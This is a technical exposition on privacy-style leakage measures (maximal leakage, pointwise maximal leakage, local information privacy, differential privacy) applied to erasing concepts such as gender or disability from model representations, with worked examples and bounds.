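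The guarantee holds only if gains are never negative. Suppose an adversary wins 1 for guessing a fair coin correctly and loses 1 for guessing wrongly. Blind guessing earns 0 on average, and channel B raises this to 0.1, so no finite factor bounds the increase.

Side information doesn't weaken the guarantee if it is independent of Z given X. Seeing Z still multiplies the adversary's chance of guessing correctly by at most e^L. The guarantee doesn't cover an adversary who has the key to an encrypted Z, because the mechanism used that key to produce Z. If the same X is released several times with fresh noise each time, the total leakage is at most the sum of the individual leakages. For example, the best accuracy on the same coin rises from 55% after one run of channel B to 57.5% after three. That is 1.15 times the accuracy of blind guessing, below the factor of 1.33 that the additive bound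 allows.

Like I(S;Z), the sum of column maxima is a convex function of the mechanism. If the utility requirement is also convex, such as a cap on the average distortion of X, a standard solver can find the mechanism with the least maximal leakage. The funnel's requirement, I(X;Z) ≥ u, is not convex, so it would cause the same difficulty here as it does for mutual information.

### A concept with two values

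The formula applies equally to the concept. Replacing X with S gives

L(S→Z) = log Σ_z max_s P(z|s),

where P(z|s) is the distribution of Z within one concept group. When S is binary, this reduces to a familiar quantity. The larger of two numbers a and b is (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2. Summing the first part over all outputs gives 1, because each group's probabilities add up to 1. Summing the second part gives the total variation (TV) between the groups. Hence

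L(S→Z) = log(1 + TV).

Makur and Singh (2023) give this identity for the sum in *Doeblin Coefficients and Related Measures*. They also show that with n equally likely values, the best guess is right with probability equal to the sum divided by n. For a binary concept, that probability is (1 + TV)/2, which is also the highest balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups) that any classifier can reach. So L(S→Z) is the log of twice the best balanced accuracy. It is 0.182 nats when the best balanced accuracy is 60%, 0.405 at 75%, and 0.693 at 100%.

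For a binary concept, then, maximal leakage is an ideal probe's performance expressed on a different scale. Trained probes give lower bounds on it. Elazar and Goldberg's second attacker recovered supposedly erased information about race from tweets with 56% accuracy on a balanced dataset, so the leakage is at least about 0.113 nats, ignoring sampling error.

Maximal leakage also detects leaks that a linear guarantee misses. LEACE's condition holds in the earlier example where Z is 0 for one group and randomly +1 or −1 for the other. But the groups share no outputs, so the total variation is 1 and L(S→Z) is log 2, the maximum.

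For a concept with k values and a maximal leakage of L, the best balanced accuracy any classifier can achieve is e^L/k. With six religious labels, a leakage of log 1.1 would limit any classifier to 18.3%, compared with 16.7% for guessing at random.

### The concept or the whole representation

L(S→Z) is the quantity that matters for concept erasure, but calculating it requires the distribution of representations within each group, which nobody knows exactly for a real language model. L(S→Z) doesn't depend on how common the groups are, but it can change if the texts within a group change. L(X→Z) depends only on the mechanism and on which inputs are possible.

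The two are linked by data processing:

L(S→Z) ≤ L(X→Z).

This follows from the definition. Z depends on S only through X, so any target an adversary could pursue through S is also a target for X, and the supremum for X is over a larger set. A designer can therefore certify that a concept is hidden by analysing the mechanism, without labelled data.

This works only if the bound on L(X→Z) is very small. A binary concept can never leak more than log 2 (0.693 nats), even if Z reveals it completely, so the inequality does not limit leakage about a binary concept when L(X→Z) is at or above that level. Below it, seeing Z cannot even double an adversary's chance of guessing anything about the input. This is a severe restriction on a representation that people want to use, and it motivates research on least-privilege learning.

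The gap between L(S→Z) and L(X→Z) can be as wide as possible. In the earlier example, where X consists of two independent fair bits, S and W, an eraser that releases only W leaks nothing about S, so L(S→Z) is 0, but L(X→Z) is log 2. An eraser that releases only S discloses the concept and has the same L(X→Z), so only L(S→Z) distinguishes the two erasers.

Wang, Lin and Fanti (2024), in *Statistic Maximal Leakage*, propose a measure between the two. It protects one named secret that the data determine, but takes the worst case over the distribution of the data, so nobody has to know that distribution. For a binary concept, the measure equals log(1 + TV), where TV is now the largest total variation between the output distributions for any input from one group and any input from the other. In the two-bit example, releasing W scores log 2, because W might be a copy of S in some other population.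 For the measure to be zero, each input in one group must give the same output distribution as every input in the other. All inputs then give the same distribution, so Z is pure noise. Erasing a single concept while keeping the rest therefore requires some knowledge of how the concept is related to the other data.

### Projection, quantising and noise

LEACE and many other erasure methods apply a fixed function to X, so L(X→Z) is the log of the number of possible outputs. Any deterministic eraser with at least two outputs leaks at least log 2 by this measure, so the inequality cannot certify it for a binary concept. A linear projection of continuous activations has infinitely many outputs, which makes L(X→Z) infinite even if the projection removes the concept perfectly. Computers store numbers with finite precision, which makes the leakage finite, but the upper limit is still 12,288 bits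 for 768 coordinates of 16 bits each.

Quantising X (rounding it to one of M values) reduces the leakage to log M. This can give a guarantee for a concept with more than M values. For example, if the rounded value Z is a single bit, no classifier can use it to identify six religious groups with a balanced accuracy above 2/6, or 33%.

Adding noise can bring the leakage below log 2, but only if X is bounded. Suppose X is a number that can lie anywhere between a and c, and the mechanism adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For continuous outputs, the formula's sum becomes an integral of the largest density. An output inside the interval is most likely when X equals that output, at the peak density of 1/(σ√(2π)). Outside the interval, the nearest endpoint is the most likely input, and the two tails together contribute 1. The leakage is therefore

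L(X→Z) = log[1 + (c − a)/(σ√(2π))].

*Generalization Error Bounds* gives this result. For Laplace noise of scale b, whose peak density is 1/(2b), the same calculation gives log[1 + (c − a)/(2b)]. The paper prints b instead of 2b, which is correct only for exponential noise. If X can be any real number, the peak density applies everywhere, so the integral is infinite. Issa and colleagues show that this happens for every continuous noise distribution, however wide. A designer who wants a finite bound must first clip the activations to a fixed range.

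With a range of −1 to 1 and σ = 1, the leakage is 0.587 nats for one coordinate. If S determines whether that coordinate is −1 or 1, the true L(S→Z) is 0.520 nats, so the bound is fairly tight in this case. But the bound is summed over coordinates. To guarantee a balanced accuracy of at most 55% for a vector with 768 such coordinates, σ would have to be about 6,400, far larger than the signal. *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms via Maximal Leakage* (Issa and Esposito, 2023) derives a bound for vectors of limited norm with Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. The paper applies it to the updates of noisy training algorithms, but it could also apply to a clipped representation.

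Treating coordinates separately can leak more than necessary. Issa and colleagues consider a long string of fair random bits, where the mechanism may change a given fraction of the bits on average. At 11%, adding noise to each bit independently leaks at least 0.78 bits per input bit, while encoding long blocks together reduces this to about 0.50. If leakage were measured by mutual information instead, independent noise would already be optimal.

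Wang and colleagues also find an advantage for quantising under their own measure. They study releasing a data table that must hide one of its marginal values, such as the share of people in some category. At practical levels of privacy, quantising distorted the data less than randomised response, which reports the true value with a fixed probability and otherwise a random one.

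## What is gained by bounding the leakage of every single output?

Channel A has a maximal leakage of only 0.00995 nats, although one output in a hundred reveals S. To rule out such a channel, a guarantee must limit the leakage of each output separately.

These guarantees limit the lift, P(s|z)/P(s). By Bayes' rule, the lift also equals P(z|s)/P(z), so an output z raises the probability of a concept value s exactly when people with that value produce the output more often than average. The logarithm of the lift is the information density, and its average is the mutual information.

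### Pointwise maximal leakage

Pointwise maximal leakage (PML) is the logarithm of the largest factor by which one particular output z can raise the chance of guessing any function of the secret. Saeidian and colleagues start from the adversary of maximal leakage, who may be after any target U that depends on the secret, and hold the output fixed:

ℓ(S→z) = sup log [max P(u|z) / max P(u)].

They prove that this equals the log of the largest lift at z:

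ℓ(S→z) = log max_s [P(s|z) / P(s)].

Seeing z cannot multiply the probability of any target value u by more than the largest lift. P(u|z) is the sum over s of P(u|s)·P(s|z), and each P(s|z) is at most P(s) times the largest lift, so P(u|z) is at most P(u) times the largest lift. Shattering reaches the limit here too, because seeing z multiplies the probability of a full-sized piece of the value with the largest lift by exactly that lift.

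On channel A, the outputs 0 and 1 each raise the probability of one value from 50% to 100%. Their PML is log 2, the most that any output can leak about a fair coin, while the blank has a PML of 0. On channel B, both outputs raise the probability of one value from 50% to 55%, so their PML is log 1.1, or 0.095 nats. Averaging each output's largest lift and then taking the logarithm gives the maximal leakage. For channel A, that is log(0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 1) = log 1.01.

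PML can therefore distinguish channels that have the same maximal leakage. Saeidian and colleagues give two channels with a maximal leakage of log 2 for a secret with three equally likely values. The first outputs the true value two thirds of the time and each wrong value one sixth of the time, so the largest lift is 2 at every output. The second has an output that occurs one time in six, and only when the secret has one particular value. That output has a lift of 3 and reveals the secret completely.

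Unlike maximal leakage, PML depends on the prior. In the earlier example where 90% of people have S = 0 and S passes through channel B, an output of 1 has a PML of 0.179 nats, almost twice its value when S is a fair coin. Side information can also raise the leakage, because it changes the adversary's prior. It can lower the leakage too. With the same 90:10 prior, an output of 0 leaks only 0.018 nats.

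An older measure of single outputs compared only the adversary's chance of guessing the secret itself before and after seeing the output. In the 90:10 example it is negative for an output of 1, which lowers the chance that the best guess is right from 90% to 88%. According to Saeidian and colleagues, its inventors dropped it partly for this reason. PML is never negative because it takes the maximum leakage over every target the adversary might guess.

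As with maximal leakage, a bound on the leakage about X also holds for S, but it doesn't help when the eraser is deterministic. The leakage ℓ(X→z) is then −log P(z), which is 13.8 nats at every output if each of a million equally likely texts has its own vector.

### Which features does a PML bound protect?

A mechanism satisfies ε-PML if no output has a PML above ε. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, prove that such a mechanism never discloses a feature whose min-entropy exceeds ε. The min-entropy of a feature U is −log max P(u). It is 0.693 for a fair coin and 0.105 for a feature whose most likely value has probability 0.9.

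The theorem follows almost directly from the definition. Seeing z multiplies the chance of guessing U by at most e^ε, so the adversary's chance is at most e^ε · max P(u). This is below 1 whenever ε is smaller than the min-entropy of U.

"Disclosure" here means that some output completely determines U, so the theorem is weaker than it sounds. If U is a fair coin, a bound of 0.69 prevents disclosure but still allows an output that leaves the adversary 99.7% sure of U. Keeping the adversary's confidence to at most 60% requires a bound of log 1.2, or 0.182.

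The theorem covers adversaries with mistaken beliefs. An output determines U only if every input that could have produced it has the same value of U, and this does not depend on how likely anyone thinks those inputs are. If an output makes one adversary certain of U, it does the same for every other adversary who considers the same inputs possible. A designer can therefore calculate ε from the true distribution without knowing what adversaries believe.

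Dwork and Naor proved that no useful mechanism can prevent every disclosure, because side information can turn a harmless release into a revealing one. For example, an adversary who knows that a certain woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman learns her height from published averages. Saeidian and colleagues therefore divide features by entropy and leave the low-entropy ones unprotected. They treat a low-entropy feature as a fact about the population that a mechanism may release, because anyone who knows the population can predict it.

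This reasoning suits aggregate statistics but fits concept erasure badly. A disability or a minority religion has low min-entropy because most people do not have it. Suppose that 10% of job applicants have a disability (S = 1). An eraser marks one in nine of the other applicants "clear" and gives everyone else a blank. The mark raises the probability of S = 0 from 90% to 100%, and a blank raises the probability of S = 1 from 10% to 11.1%. Each is a lift of 10/9, so the eraser satisfies 0.105-PML. But an employer who interviews only "clear" applicants will exclude every disabled one.

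### Local information privacy

The "clear" mark does its damage by reducing a probability to zero, while PML measures only increases. Local information privacy (LIP) limits changes in both directions. A mechanism satisfies ε-LIP if, for every concept value s and every output z,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(s|z)/P(s) ≤ e^ε.

The right-hand inequality is ε-PML. The left-hand one means that no output can rule out a concept value or make it much less likely than before.

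| | Channel A | Channel B | "Clear" marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal leakage | 0.010 nats | 0.095 nats | 0.105 nats |
| Highest PML of any output | 0.693 nats | 0.095 nats | 0.105 nats |
| Lowest lift | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Smallest ε for LIP | none | 0.105 | none |

No finite ε works for channel A, because an output of 0 rules out S = 1. On channel B, an output that multiplies the probability of one value of S by 1.1 multiplies the probability of the other by 0.9. The lower bound determines ε, because log 0.9 is −0.105, slightly further from zero than log 1.1.

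Information privacy began with centralised databases. Saeidian and colleagues credit it in part to Calmon and Fawaz, whose *Privacy Against Statistical Inference* (2012) frames privacy as a matter of what an adversary can infer from released data. *Achieving Dalenius' Goal of Data Privacy with Practical Assumptions* (2017) uses the name ε-information privacy and ranks the condition above a bound on mutual information.

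*Context-aware Data Aggregation with Localized Information Privacy* (Jiang, Li and Tandon, 2018) adapted it for people who randomise their own data before sending it to a collector they don't trust. The paper bounds every pair of input and output because mutual information limits only the average leakage. The secret in that paper is the input itself. *Local Information Privacy and Its Application to Privacy-Preserving Data Aggregation* (2020) adds a hidden variable correlated with the input and allows for a set of possible priors. *On the Lift, Related Privacy Measures, and Applications to Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs* (Zarrabian, Ding and Sadeghi, 2023) states the condition for a sensitive feature S that affects Z only through X, which is the form concept erasure needs.

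Even without a separate lower bound, a PML bound below log[1/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of the rarest value, guarantees that no output excludes any value. If an output excluded the value s, the remaining values would share all the probability, so at least one of them would have a lift of 1/(1 − P(s)) or more. Saeidian and colleagues show that this threshold is exact. The threshold is 0.693 for a fair coin, 0.182 for six equally likely religious labels and 0.105 for the disability example, but only 0.001 if the rarest value has a probability of one in a thousand. The lower bound in LIP therefore matters most when one of the groups is small.

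No amount of Gaussian noise achieves LIP. Suppose S determines whether a coordinate is −1 or 1, and the mechanism adds Gaussian noise to it. The ratio between the two groups' densities grows without limit as the output becomes more extreme, so a sufficiently extreme output makes one value of S almost certain. Laplace noise of scale b keeps the ratio at or below e^(2/b). With b = 10, the log-lifts range from −0.105 to 0.095, the same as on channel B.

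### Separate limits for rises and falls

The lift of a value cannot exceed 1/P(s), but it can fall all the way to zero. Zarrabian and colleagues measured this asymmetry in 1,000 randomly generated joint distributions, with 5 values of S and 17 of X. The log of the highest lift at an output ranged from 0.02 to 1.64, and the log of the lowest ranged from −12 to −0.06. They therefore propose asymmetric LIP, which sets a separate limit for each direction:

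e^(−ε_l) ≤ P(s|z)/P(s) ≤ e^(ε_u).

Making ε_l larger than ε_u lets a mechanism keep more of X. Zarrabian and colleagues justify this by arguing that very low lifts are rare. Log-lifts below −6 almost never occurred in their simulations. But rarity also lets channel A pass an average-case test. With ε_l = 6, an output could reduce the probability of a disability from 10% to 0.025%, and an employer could use it almost as effectively as a "clear" mark.

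### The watchdog mechanism

The watchdog mechanism alters only those values of X that would reveal too much. It needs the joint distribution of S and X, and it works as follows:

1. For each x, calculate the lift P(s|x)/P(s) of every concept value.
2. If all these lifts are within the limits, release x unchanged.
3. Otherwise, replace x with a symbol that does not depend on which of the high-risk values it was. The simplest choice is a single symbol for all of them.

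The replacement symbol is also an output, and its lifts are P(H|s)/P(H), where H is the set of high-risk values. These lifts can still exceed the limits, even though Zarrabian and colleagues cite a proof that no other way of randomising the values in H leaks less. If X has only one high-risk value, for instance, the symbol merely renames that value and has the same lifts.

The watchdog works perfectly on the outputs of channel A. It passes the blanks unchanged and merges 0 and 1 into one symbol, which is equally likely under both values of S. It does badly when X consists of two independent fair bits, S and W. Every value of X then reveals S, so the watchdog merges all four values and destroys W along with S.

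Zarrabian and colleagues reduce this loss by merging high-risk values in smaller groups. Their algorithm starts a group with the riskiest value, then repeatedly adds the value that lowers the group's risk most. Once the group is within the limits, it starts another with the remaining values. If the last group can't be brought within the limits, it merges that group with earlier ones until the combined group is. In the two-bit example, each group contains one value with S = 0 and one with S = 1. This leaves two outputs, which keep half the information in X and leak nothing about S.

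### Optimal random response

Optimal random response finds the mechanism that keeps the most information about X, measured by I(X;Z), while satisfying LIP. It is a counterpart to the privacy funnel that limits leakage at every output instead of on average. The method begins with the outputs:

1. Describe each possible output z by the probabilities P(x|z) that it would give to the values of X.
2. Keep only the descriptions for which every lift is within the limits. Since P(s|z) is a weighted sum of the P(x|z), these limits are linear, and the permitted descriptions form a convex polytope.
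3. List the corners of the polytope. Only the corners matter, because splitting any other output into corners never increases the remaining uncertainty about X.
4. Use linear programming to choose how often each corner occurs. The corners must average out to the true distribution of X, and the program minimises the remaining uncertainty about X.

In the two-bit example with ε = 0.105, every corner gives one value of S a probability of 55% and the other 45%. One optimal mechanism releases W unchanged and sends S through channel B. It keeps 0.698 nats of information about X, barely more than the 0.693 nats that merging in groups keeps without leaking anything.

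The differences were larger in simulations by Zarrabian and colleagues. With 17 values of X and ε = 1, the watchdog kept an average of 52% of the information in X when it merged all the high-risk values together, and about 83% when it merged them in groups. Optimal random response kept 94%. Tightening the upper limit to 0.7 and loosening the lower one to 1.3 improved both the basic watchdog and optimal random response.

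The number of corners grows exponentially with the number of values of X, so the optimal method soon becomes impractical. Solving the problem separately within each group came close to the optimum and also worked with 200 values of X and 15 of S. A language model's activations take far more values than that, so a designer would first have to quantise them.

### Allowing rare failures

A limit on the leakage of every output can be too strict. For example, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the coordinate that is −1 or 1 depending on S leaves only about 3 outputs in 10,000 with a PML above 0.3, but the PML of the most extreme outputs comes arbitrarily close to 0.693.

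Even a harmless statistic can fail a bound on the leakage of every output, because one very unlikely output may leak a lot. Saeidian and colleagues discuss answering, without noise, whether a database contains more than a certain number of women. Suppose it holds 100 people, each a woman with probability ½, and the question is whether there are more than 30. "Yes" leaks 0.00004 nats about the database. "No" would leak about 10 nats, but its probability is only 4 in 100,000.

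Saeidian and colleagues therefore define a weaker guarantee, (ε, δ)-PML, which allows the leakage to exceed ε with probability at most δ:

P[ℓ(S→Z) > ε] ≤ δ.

Channel A satisfies this with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01.

Such a tail guarantee can break when someone processes Z further. The paper that introduced it already contained a counterexample. Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi (2026), in *Information Leakage Envelopes*, give a similar one and work out how far the guarantee can fail. Their secret has four equally likely values, and the mechanism has four outputs with these probabilities:

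| Secret | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Outputs 1 and 2 each occur 5% of the time and reveal the secret, so their PML is log 4, or 1.386 nats. Outputs 3 and 4 each occur 45% of the time. Their largest lift is 0.5/0.45 = 10/9, so their PML is at most log(10/9), or 0.105 nats. The mechanism therefore satisfies the tail guarantee with ε = 0.105 and δ = 0.1.

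Suppose a later step merges output 1 with output 3, and output 2 with output 4. Each merged output occurs half the time. When the secret is 4, the first merged output has a probability of 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, which gives its largest lift, 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. By symmetry, the other merged output has the same largest lift. Both therefore have a PML of 0.182, so the probability that the PML exceeds 0.105 has risen from 10% to 100%.

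The merger adds no information about the secret. It lowers maximal leakage from log 1.4 to log 1.2, and the worst output leaks far less than before. But it also spreads a few complete disclosures across all the outputs, and the diluted leakage is still above the threshold.

Later layers of a neural network often merge outputs in this way. Rounding, pooling and setting negative numbers to zero can all map different vectors to the same one. Suppose an eraser edits layer 12 of a model, and its designer proves that at most 1% of the edited vectors leak more than ε. The same claim may be false at layer 13 or for the hiring decision that the model produces. ε-PML and ε-LIP still hold at later layers, because the lift at a merged output is a weighted average of the lifts at the outputs that went into it.

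Saeidian and colleagues try two alternatives modelled on a common relaxation of differential privacy. One fails on the same example, and the other still holds after processing, but its δ does not limit how often the leakage exceeds ε. They define the PML envelope as the smallest ε that the leakage exceeds with probability at most δ after any further processing. In their example, the envelope at δ = 0.1 is log 4, because an adversary can blend a tiny share of output 3 into output 1, raising the probability of almost complete disclosure to just above 10%.

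The envelope is usually hard to compute, but Saeidian and colleagues prove that it is at most L + log(1/δ), where L is the maximal leakage. Their proof applies Markov's inequality to e^ℓ. Since PML is never negative, applying the inequality to e^ℓ − 1 instead gives a tighter bound:

log[1 + (e^L − 1)/δ].

For channel A, this is log(1 + 0.01/δ), and it equals the envelope until it reaches the maximum of log 2. At δ = 0.1, an adversary can mix blanks with the revealing outputs until one output in ten has a lift of 1.1. Channel B has an envelope of 0.095 at every δ, because both of its outputs leak the same amount. Channel A is therefore safer if the accepted failure rate is above 10%, and channel B is safer if it is below.

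## How does differential privacy bound mutual information with a concept?

To prove local information privacy, a designer has to know how common each concept value is (the prior). Differential privacy doesn't require this because it compares a mechanism's outputs on one input with its outputs on another.

In the original, central version, a trusted curator holds a dataset and publishes something computed from it, such as an average or a trained model. Call the published result Y. The curator's mechanism satisfies ε-differential privacy (ε-DP) if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any event A,

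P(Y ∈ A | D) ≤ e^ε · P(Y ∈ A | D′).

Here "differ" means that one record has been replaced. Some authors instead say that two datasets differ when one has an extra record. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2010) shows that the privacy loss from replacing a record is then up to 2ε, since a replacement is a removal and an addition.

The local version has no trusted curator. Ünsal and Önen (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy*, give the example of people who publish randomised versions of their own data on a social network. A mechanism satisfies ε-local differential privacy (ε-LDP) if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any output z,

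P(z|x) ≤ e^ε · P(z|x′).

*Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2013) traces the idea to Warner, who proposed in the 1960s that people answer embarrassing survey questions at random some of the time. Channel B is a survey of this kind. Its largest ratio is 0.55/0.45, so ε is log(11/9), or 0.20. Channel A has no finite ε, as with local information privacy.

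Local privacy needs far more noise. The standard method adds Laplace noise of scale s/ε to every published number, where s is the largest total change in those numbers that a change in the input can cause. If 10,000 people each contribute a number between −1 and 1, replacing one person moves the average by at most 0.0002, so a curator needs a scale of only 0.001 for ε = 0.2. Someone releasing a single vector of 768 coordinates in the same range must allow for every coordinate to change, which requires a scale of 7,680 for the same ε.

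### Training records, inputs and concept values

A company might train an encoder on biographies and then use it to turn job applications into vectors. Differential privacy could protect three things in this case.

| What the company protects | What must have similar output probabilities | Limit on what a new applicant's vector reveals about gender |
|---|---|---|
| One training record | Training on any two collections that differ in one biography | None |
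| The input | Encoding any two applications | Yes |
| The concept value | Encoding a random man's application and a random woman's | Yes |

Differentially private training adds noise while the model learns so that no single training record has much influence on the result, but it does not erase a concept. For example, an encoder that copies its input unchanged ignores the training data, so it satisfies 0-DP for every training record, yet its output reveals everything its input reveals.

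An encoder that does learn from its data can have the same problem. Suppose hundreds of thousands of biographies contain words that correlate with gender. Removing one biography barely changes what the model learns about those words, so private training need not suppress the pattern. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2025) describes the aim of differential privacy as revealing facts about the population while protecting individuals. The link between a word and a gender is such a fact, and an adversary can apply it to people who were never in the training data.

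An encoder that satisfies ε-LDP protects its input. An adversary who sees a vector can hardly tell which application it came from, and therefore learns little about the applicant's gender. The guarantee does not cover the training records, which someone might still recover from the encoder's weights.

Protecting only the concept value is closest to concept erasure. It requires P(z|s) ≤ e^ε · P(z|s′) for any two concept values, and allows the output to reveal other differences between inputs. In the earlier example where X consists of two independent fair bits, S and W, releasing W alone satisfies this with ε = 0. The same release has no finite ε for X, because two inputs with different values of W never produce the same output. As with maximal leakage, though, a designer who knows only the mechanism can prove only the guarantee for X.

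### From a private input to a bound on mutual information

LDP for the input always implies LDP for the concept, with the same ε. Within one concept group, the probability of an output is an average over the inputs in that group:

P(z|s) = Σ_x P(x|s) P(z|x).

An average lies between its smallest and largest terms, so for any two concept values

P(z|s) ≤ max_x P(z|x) ≤ e^ε · min_x P(z|x) ≤ e^ε · P(z|s′).

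The argument needs only the chain S → X → Z. It therefore holds for every concept and every distribution of inputs.

Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, use this limit on ratios to find the largest possible Kullback–Leibler divergence between two groups. Let r(z) = P(z|s)/P(z|s′), which always lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε. When z is drawn from the group s′, the average of r is 1, because the probabilities P(z|s) add up to 1, and the average of r log r is the divergence KL(P(·|s) ‖ P(·|s′)).

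Since r log r is a convex function, its average is largest when r takes only the two extreme values. For r to average 1, it must equal e^ε with probability 1/(e^ε + 1) and e^(−ε) otherwise. The average of r log r is then

ε · (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = ε · tanh(ε/2).

Mutual information is the average divergence between P(·|s) and the overall distribution of Z, which is a mixture of the groups. Divergence is convex in its second argument, so the divergence from a mixture is at most the average of the divergences from its parts:

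I(S;Z) ≤ Σ P(s)P(s′) KL(P(·|s) ‖ P(·|s′)) ≤ ε · tanh(ε/2) ≤ min(ε, ε²).

The sum runs over all pairs of concept values. The last expression is easier to remember but looser, since tanh(ε/2) is less than both 1 and ε/2.

For channel B, tanh(ε/2) is 0.1, so the bound is 0.020 nats, while the true value is 0.0050. The bound on the divergence between the two groups is exact here, so the whole gap comes from the final step. The overall distribution lies halfway between the groups, and divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so each group's divergence from the overall distribution is about a quarter of its divergence from the other group.

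We can easily recover half of this loss. Pairs with s = s′ contribute nothing to the sum, so we can multiply the bound by 1 − Σ P(s)², the probability that two randomly chosen people have different concept values. For a fair coin, this gives 0.010 nats. If 90% of people have S = 0, it gives 0.0036 nats, again about twice the true value of 0.0018.

### Sharper bounds

Duchi and colleagues take into account how strongly the original representation encodes the concept. They bound the sum of the two divergences between the groups, one in each direction, by

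min(4, e^(2ε)) · (e^ε − 1)² · TV²,

where TV is the total variation between the distributions of X in the two groups. For a binary concept with P(S=1) = p, multiplying this by p(1 − p) gives a bound on I(S;Z).

If X determines S, TV is 1 and the bound for channel B is 0.018 nats, slightly better than 0.020. The improvement is larger when X carries little information about the concept. Suppose X is a copy of S that is wrong 10% of the time, and channel B takes X as input. TV is then 0.8, which multiplies the bound by 0.64, giving 0.012 nats. The true leakage falls in the same proportion, from 0.0050 to 0.0032. To use this bound with real activations, a designer needs an upper limit on TV. A probe gives only a lower limit, so the safe choice is to assume that TV is 1.

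Asoodeh, Aliakbarpour and Calmon (2021), in *Local Differential Privacy Is Equivalent to Contraction of $E_{\gamma}$-Divergence*, prove a bound that works better for large ε:

I(S;Z) ≤ (1 − e^(−ε)) · I(S;X).

Every ε-LDP mechanism therefore destroys at least a fraction e^(−ε) of the information that X has about S. For channel B, this gives an upper bound of 0.126 nats, which is far too high. But the bound never exceeds the entropy of S, whereas ε·tanh(ε/2) exceeds the entropy of a fair coin once ε is above about 1.25.

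Wang, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mutual Information Optimally Local Private Discrete Distribution Estimation*, work out the exact maximum for a secret with d equally likely values. The best mechanism reports a random set of k values, which includes the true one more often than chance would. The maximum is the larger of two values of

[k e^ε log(d e^ε/m) + (d − k) log(d/m)] / m, with m = k e^ε + d − k,

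taken at the whole numbers on either side of k = d(εe^ε − e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)².

With d = 2 and k = 1, the best mechanism is Warner's survey, and channel B leaks the maximum its ε allows. The table compares the bounds for a fair coin when X = S, for channel B and for a survey with ε = 2, in which 12% of answers are false.

| Upper bound on I(S;Z) | ε = 0.20 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cuff and Yu, ε·tanh(ε/2) | 0.020 | 1.52 |
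| The same, without identical pairs | 0.010 | 0.76 |
| Duchi and colleagues | 0.018 | 40.8 |
| Asoodeh and colleagues | 0.126 | 0.60 |
| Wang and colleagues (exact) | 0.0050 | 0.33 |

At ε = 2, only the last two bounds are below 0.693 nats, the entropy of the coin.

The exact maximum hardly depends on the number of values. For six equally likely religious labels and channel B's ε, the best mechanism reports three labels and includes the true one 55% of the time, which also leaks 0.0050 nats. Evaluating the formula at the best k, without rounding k to a whole number, gives an upper limit that doesn't depend on d and is about ε²/8 for small ε.

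The limit also applies when some values of the secret are more likely than others. As in the shattering construction, we can split each value into equally likely pieces. Z depends on the piece only through the value it came from, so Z has the same mutual information with the piece as with the original secret.

A skewed binary concept has an even smaller bound. Asoodeh and colleagues quote a result of Kairouz and colleagues that reduces to ½p(1 − p)ε² for a binary concept if ε is small enough. If 90% of people have S = 0, the bound for channel B is 0.0018 nats, which matches the true value.

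These limits also apply to X, since S can be X itself. A mechanism with ε = 0.2 retains at most 0.0050 nats about the entire input, however many coordinates the vector has. Raising ε to 10 allows up to 6.7 nats, but the mechanism can then reveal a binary concept almost perfectly. LDP doesn't add noise selectively to one concept, so hiding gender this way also hides nearly everything else, including job skills.

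The same premise also limits how accurately a classifier can predict the concept. Asoodeh and colleagues cite another result from Kairouz and colleagues, that an ε-LDP mechanism multiplies total variation (TV) by at most tanh(ε/2). The best balanced accuracy for a binary concept is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is measured between the two classes' distributions of Z, so no classifier's balanced accuracy can exceed e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This limit is 55% for ε = 0.2, 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4.

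### Allowing a small probability of failure

Gaussian noise satisfies neither ε-DP nor ε-LDP for any finite ε, for the same reason that it fails local information privacy. Designers who want to use it rely on a weaker condition with a second parameter. A mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-LDP if, for any two inputs and any event A,

P(Z ∈ A | x) ≤ e^ε · P(Z ∈ A | x′) + δ.

The central version, (ε, δ)-DP, makes the same change to the comparison between datasets. People often call both versions approximate privacy and call the versions with δ = 0 pure privacy.

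For a whole dataset, even a tiny δ can remove the limit on mutual information. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (De, 2011) shows that a purely private mechanism (δ = 0) leaks at most 3εn nats about a dataset of n records, whatever the dataset's distribution. It also constructs a mechanism with δ > 0 that leaks almost everything about a dataset of n bits, even though ε can be arbitrarily small and δ shrinks exponentially with n.

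The construction starts with a list of 2^m possible datasets, where m is slightly smaller than n, and any two of them differ in a fixed fraction of their records. The true dataset is chosen at random from this list. The mechanism answers a long series of questions about it and adds Gaussian noise to each answer. The noise is large enough to hide a change in one record, but the possible datasets differ in so many records that their answers remain far apart. An adversary who picks the dataset whose answers are closest to the published ones almost always identifies the true dataset.

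Pure privacy prevents this because its guarantee weakens gradually as more records change. If k records differ, the ratio is at most e^(kε). With approximate privacy, δ also grows, and Cuff and Yu give its new value as δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With ε = 0.1 and 200 records that differ, a δ of one in ten billion becomes 0.46.

A concept with few values escapes this problem under local privacy. LDP compares any two inputs directly, so there is no chain of small changes along which δ can grow. The averaging argument also still works, so (ε, δ)-LDP for X implies (ε, δ)-LDP for S. Asoodeh and colleagues then prove that

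I(S;Z) ≤ [1 − (1 − δ)e^(−ε)] · I(S;X),

and I(S;X) is at most H(S), so even a failure can leak no more than the concept itself.

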